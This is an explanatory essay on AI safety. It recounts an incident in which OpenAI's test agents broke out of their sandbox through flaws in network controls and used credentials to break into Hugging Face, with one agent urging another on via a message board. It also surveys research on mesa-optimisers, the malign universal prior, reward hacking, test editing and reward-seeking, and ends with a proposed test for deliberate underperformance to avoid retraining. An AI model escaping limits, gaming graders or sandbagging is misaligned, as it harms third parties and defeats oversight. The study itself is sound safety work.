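Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when an AI-assisted system connected several unusual signals in its security records. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. An OpenAI alert flagged unusual use of credentials on 19 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to the attack the next day. But in late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who responded to the outage in July didn't understand how serious this was.

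The harm was significant but limited. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, and confirmed that its published software was clean. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) reports that the agents also reached five customer datasets. According to OpenAI, some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, but the incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products. OpenAI also delayed several large training runs.

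OpenAI has an interest in how people see the incident, but Hugging Face wrote its disclosure before it knew OpenAI was involved, and the two accounts agree on the main events.

Many of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't have raised their scores.

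#### When an agent breaks its limits

This attack spread because a service inside the sandbox could reach the internet and because working credentials were available there. Latent universality didn't cause the attack, since OpenAI had deliberately given the agents tools for running code.

The incident also reveals a weakness in the argument that permissions determine the possible harm, because a restriction is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. These agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they found several previously unknown flaws in the software meant to block it. A less skilled model with the same interpreter would probably have stayed inside its sandbox. Skill at finding and exploiting flaws can therefore turn narrow permissions into broad ones, which universality alone cannot do.

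The message board also shows how text alone can contribute to an attack. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. But other agents read the board and refused to take part.

The software around a model can also affect how likely it is to attack. OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards in its public products. It later found that ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. This result is encouraging for ordinary deployments, but it only measures what the model tends to do, so deployers can't treat it as a guarantee.

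OpenAI has since added network controls intended to ensure that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet. It has also expanded its monitoring of the written reasoning of models that use tools. If the people on call can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

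## Whether a model could come to run a program with goals of its own

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used forbidden means, but they were working on a task OpenAI had given them. A further worry is that a model might pursue a goal nobody gave it. The universality proofs can seem to support this worry, because a system that can run any program can run one that plans an escape from its developer.

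### Capacity, disposition and goals

A system's *capacity* is what it could compute if someone supplied the right input. Its *disposition* is what it tends to compute on the inputs it receives. A system is *goal-directed* if it chooses actions for the result they produce and switches to others when they stop producing it.

Universality concerns only which programs a system can run. Llama and the loop around it could run an escape-planning program if someone supplied one, but so could a laptop, and that is not evidence that the laptop is inclined to escape. The random networks that passed the same test as Llama are an even clearer case, because they have this capacity without having learned anything.

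A model's disposition can also change without any obvious change in its capacity. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues describe preliminary experiments at Anthropic on *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but contained no examples of it. This alone made cheating more common in some cases and less common in others.

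### How training could produce an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that training might produce goals. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser by this definition, because only its designer searched for a way to do that.

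Training is an optimiser, since it searches for parameters that lower a penalty or raise a reward. The network it finds might be one too, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below". Their argument can be put in five steps:

1. Training selects networks for their results, whatever goes on inside them.
2. On some tasks, the best network that training can find is one that searches for good actions.
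3. That network needs an objective to guide its search, and the developers don't write this objective themselves.
4. Several different objectives may give equally good results during training, so the network may acquire one that the developers didn't intend.
5. In a new situation, the network could then pursue the wrong objective with all its skill.

Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. If every door in training is red, the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective would go to the furniture.

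Hubinger and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why training might favour a network that searches. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ situations, each of which needs its own strategy. A network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself costs $f(x)$ bits to build, so the total for each situation is

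$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose each bit of inner search takes ten bits of training. In an environment with five situations, those ten bits could instead provide two bits of ready-made strategy for each situation, so inner search is worse. With 1,000 situations, they could provide only a hundredth of a bit for each, so building a network that searches is much better.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model. Its assumption that every situation needs a completely different strategy fits language badly, because a skill such as addition is useful in many texts. They also assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

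### Testing the conditions on current models

The paper predates chatbots, so its list of conditions that favour inner search can serve as a rough test of systems its authors hadn't seen:

| Condition | Why it favours search | Current language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varied tasks | Search can find a new answer for each case | Clearly met |
| Pressure towards compact solutions | A method for finding answers takes less space than the answers | Partly met; models learn general methods but also memorise a lot |
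| A need to predict people | A network that models human planning could reuse the same machinery | Clearly met, since people wrote most of the training text |
| A large and flexible network | It has room for a search algorithm | Clearly met |
| A gradual path to search | Training works in small steps, so a half-built search must already help | Unknown |
| Little pressure to answer quickly | Search takes many steps | Met in written reasoning, but not in a single forward pass |
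| Memory for intermediate results | The network can build on earlier work | Met through text and saved notes |

The path-finding puzzles described earlier suggest that ordinary training may well let a model learn search gradually, since it mixes easy and hard problems.

Current models therefore meet most of the conditions, at least when they reason in writing. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday for under £800 can often watch it propose several trips, compare their prices and choose one. This is a search guided by an objective, but the user supplied the objective, and it has no obvious influence after the conversation ends. The conditions in the table all concern whether a network will search, not whether it will have a lasting objective of its own.

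Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make mesa-optimisers less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general one. The companies that build chatbots have mostly trained general systems.

### A predictor that weighs every program

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger way for goals to get into a predictor. His thought experiment concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible program. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the idea with further examples.

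The predictor uses the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior. It gives the text $x$ the probability

$$P(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal machine, $p$ is a program for it and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. To predict what comes next, it discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far and lets the rest vote according to their weights. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is 20 bits longer than another counts for about a millionth as much.

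Christiano's argument has roughly these premises:

1. There is no limit on running time, so the predictor includes short programs that simulate entire universes.
2. Intelligent beings evolve in some of those universes.
3. Some of the beings work out that people elsewhere use this kind of predictor to make important decisions, and want to influence them.
4. The beings control the part of their universe that serves as the program's output. They make it match the data the predictor has already seen, so the predictor keeps their program.
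5. Programs like theirs have enough combined weight to affect the prediction.

If all this is true, the beings can wait for an important decision and then change their output to suit themselves.

The claim about weight is the most surprising. An honest program for predicting a camera's readings has to specify the laws of our universe and pick out that camera from everything that ever exists, which could take many bits. The beings' program has to specify only the laws of their universe and a simple place to read the output. The beings can work out which camera matters, and their thinking doesn't make the program longer.

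One reply is that nobody can build the predictor, because its prior is uncomputable. A practical version would have to limit running time, which counts heavily against programs that simulate a universe for billions of years. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, so no one can simply calculate whether the beings would win.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different doubt. The beings live inside one of the programs the predictor runs, so they have far less computing power than the predictor. The argument works only if they can understand the predictor well enough to manipulate it, even though they can't run it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency.

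The beings also can't deceive the predictor very often, because it discards their program once the program makes a definite prediction that turns out to be wrong. This limits the damage if each error does little harm, but it helps little if a single wrong prediction could be disastrous.

The argument doesn't apply to trained networks. A network has one set of parameters, which training improves in small steps, rather than a weighted list of all programs. Its forward pass is also far too short to simulate the history of a universe. If part of the network began to simulate a civilisation, training would develop that part further only if it improved the network's predictions almost immediately.

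A more ordinary version of the idea does apply to language models. Predicting what people write often requires some model of what they want. A network that continues a thriller may represent the villain's aims, and if its output controlled an agent, those aims could influence real actions. But the network represents these aims because they help it predict the story, and a different prompt can replace them with someone else's.

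### Algorithms inside networks

Researchers have found that networks can contain algorithms nobody put there. Some of the best evidence comes from *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

In 2023 von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues tested whether this can work like gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a network's parameters. For *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, they trained small transformers on lists of inputs and outputs. A new random linear function generated each list, and the network had to predict the output for one more input. Starting from zero, one step of gradient descent on the examples $(x_i, y_i)$ gives the prediction

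$$\hat{y}=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

for a new input $x$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, the prediction for an input of 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is 6. A simplified attention layer can do the same calculation, because it adds up the example outputs and weights each by how well its input matches the new one.

The researchers set the parameters of one such layer by hand to perform this step, then trained another layer from scratch. The two layers made almost identical predictions, even for inputs outside the training range. This is strong evidence about a small network trained only on regression, but much weaker evidence about chatbots. In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected that the order of the examples affects in-context learning and ordinary gradient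 descent differently. When they compared the two in LLaMA-7B, a real language model, the results often differed.

There is also evidence of look-ahead. In 2024 Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network in Leela, a strong chess program (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). Leela normally combines its network with a hand-written search, but the researchers switched off the search so that the network had to choose each move in one forward pass. To exclude positions with an obvious answer, they used puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't.

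They then replaced the network's activations for one square of the board with activations from a slightly altered position. This made little difference for most squares, but the network often failed to find the right move when they changed the square that its *next* move would use, after the opponent's reply. A probe could also identify that square about 92 per cent of the time, and did much worse on an untrained network. A follow-up by Diogo Cruz in 2025 found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though the look-ahead varied a lot between positions.

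These experiments show that the network uses information about future moves, but not that it runs a general search, which would involve generating many lines of play and scoring each one. It may instead have learned many tactical patterns that each extend a few moves ahead.

Good performance alone doesn't show which algorithm a network uses, because two networks can give the same answers by different methods. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on rules in which any token could fill an abstract role. The researchers tested for an inner representation of the role by changing it in the activations and checking whether the answer changed too. Models with a vocabulary of only 100 tokens solved new examples but mostly failed this test. Much longer training eventually produced the role-based method as well.

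None of these algorithms has the kind of goal that worries people. The regression network reduces its error on the examples it is given, and Leela looks for good moves in the current position. Similarly, a satnav searches for the fastest route to whatever address the driver enters but has no preference about where to go. Researchers would have evidence of a lasting goal only if a model kept steering towards the same outcome across different tasks, even when the people directing it wanted something else.

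### Whose approval a model seeks

The closest experiment so far tested whether reinforcement learning makes models aim for the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work. A model with this goal usually behaves like one whose goal is to do what its developer intends, because developers try to reward what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two goals by changing what the model believed.

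The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions of them. One copy might learn that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other copy would learn the reverse. They call the copies *reward-seeking* if both then write in the style they think the grader prefers. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, so they contained no model behaviour to copy.

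The researchers found they had to give each copy two conflicting preferences. In an earlier version, they told a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders only that EU law required list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leaders must support EU law, so it used list comprehensions to please them.

They applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later copies sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, preferences changed much less from the earlier copies to the later ones, so it is unlikely that the later copies had just become more responsive to any new information.

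They also tried a case with a moral element. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| What the documents taught | Early copy | Late copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

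The late copy had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents. The rate hardly changed after it saw documents saying that the leaders wanted honesty, but fell nearly to zero after it saw documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty therefore depended largely on what it expected to score well.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

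The o3 result comes from one training run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. A first attempt to repeat it on another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. This could mean that Olmo's training didn't encourage reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may only mean that the method needs more adjustment.

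Real differences between models are also plausible. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss models carry a tendency to cheat from one coding problem to another much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models do. A toy model in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests this may be partly because reinforcement learning tends to amplify whatever traits a model starts with.

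### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model doesn't need to think about reward to earn it. It could learn a separate set of habits for each training environment, such as a coding exercise or a maths problem. *Physics of RL toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward*, a forum post, models the competition between such habits and reasoning about the grader. In one environment, the expected reward is

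$$R=p\,s_g+(1-p)\,s_h$$

where $p$ is the proportion of attempts in which the model reasons about the grader, $s_g$ is its average reward on those attempts and $s_h$ is its average reward on the rest. Training increases $p$ as long as $s_g$ is higher than $s_h$. But if $p$ starts close to zero, the model gets most of its practice with ordinary habits, and these may catch up before reasoning about the grader becomes common.

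Training in more environments changes the outcome if reasoning about the grader carries over from one environment to the next and local habits don't. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training attempts to use. With ten environments, the model practices each set of local habits in about 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that number falls to ten, but a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000.

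Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It likewise predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Hubinger and colleagues' formula favours inner search for much the same reason, since a general method is more useful when there are more situations to use it in.

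That reasoning applies equally to good strategies. A commenter on the forum post points out that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety favours reward-seeking over other general skills only if thinking about the grader brings extra reward, for example because the grader has flaws that a model can exploit. Developers can reduce that advantage by fixing the flaws they find.

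### From reward to lasting aims

Reward-seeking is closer to having a goal than anything found in the chess network, because the model changes its behaviour to get the same result from different graders. It is still a limited kind of goal. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking can depend on context, so a model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like an effort to do well in training and tests.

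How long the goal lasts matters a great deal. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, another forum post, distinguishes models whose goal is reward on the current task from those whose goal is reward beyond it. A model of the first kind has little reason to hide its behaviour to stay in use, so people are more likely to notice that behaviour. A model of the second kind might behave well for a long time to gain influence later.

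Existing results can't distinguish a model that values a high score for its own sake from one that values it as a way to protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the common view that o3 only wanted reward on the current task, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

A variation on the same experiment might help, in which researchers teach one copy of a model that a low score on the next task would protect it from retraining, and another copy that the score would not affect retraining. A model whose only goal is a high score on the task should do equally well in both cases. If the first copy deliberately did badly, that would be evidence of a goal beyond the task.
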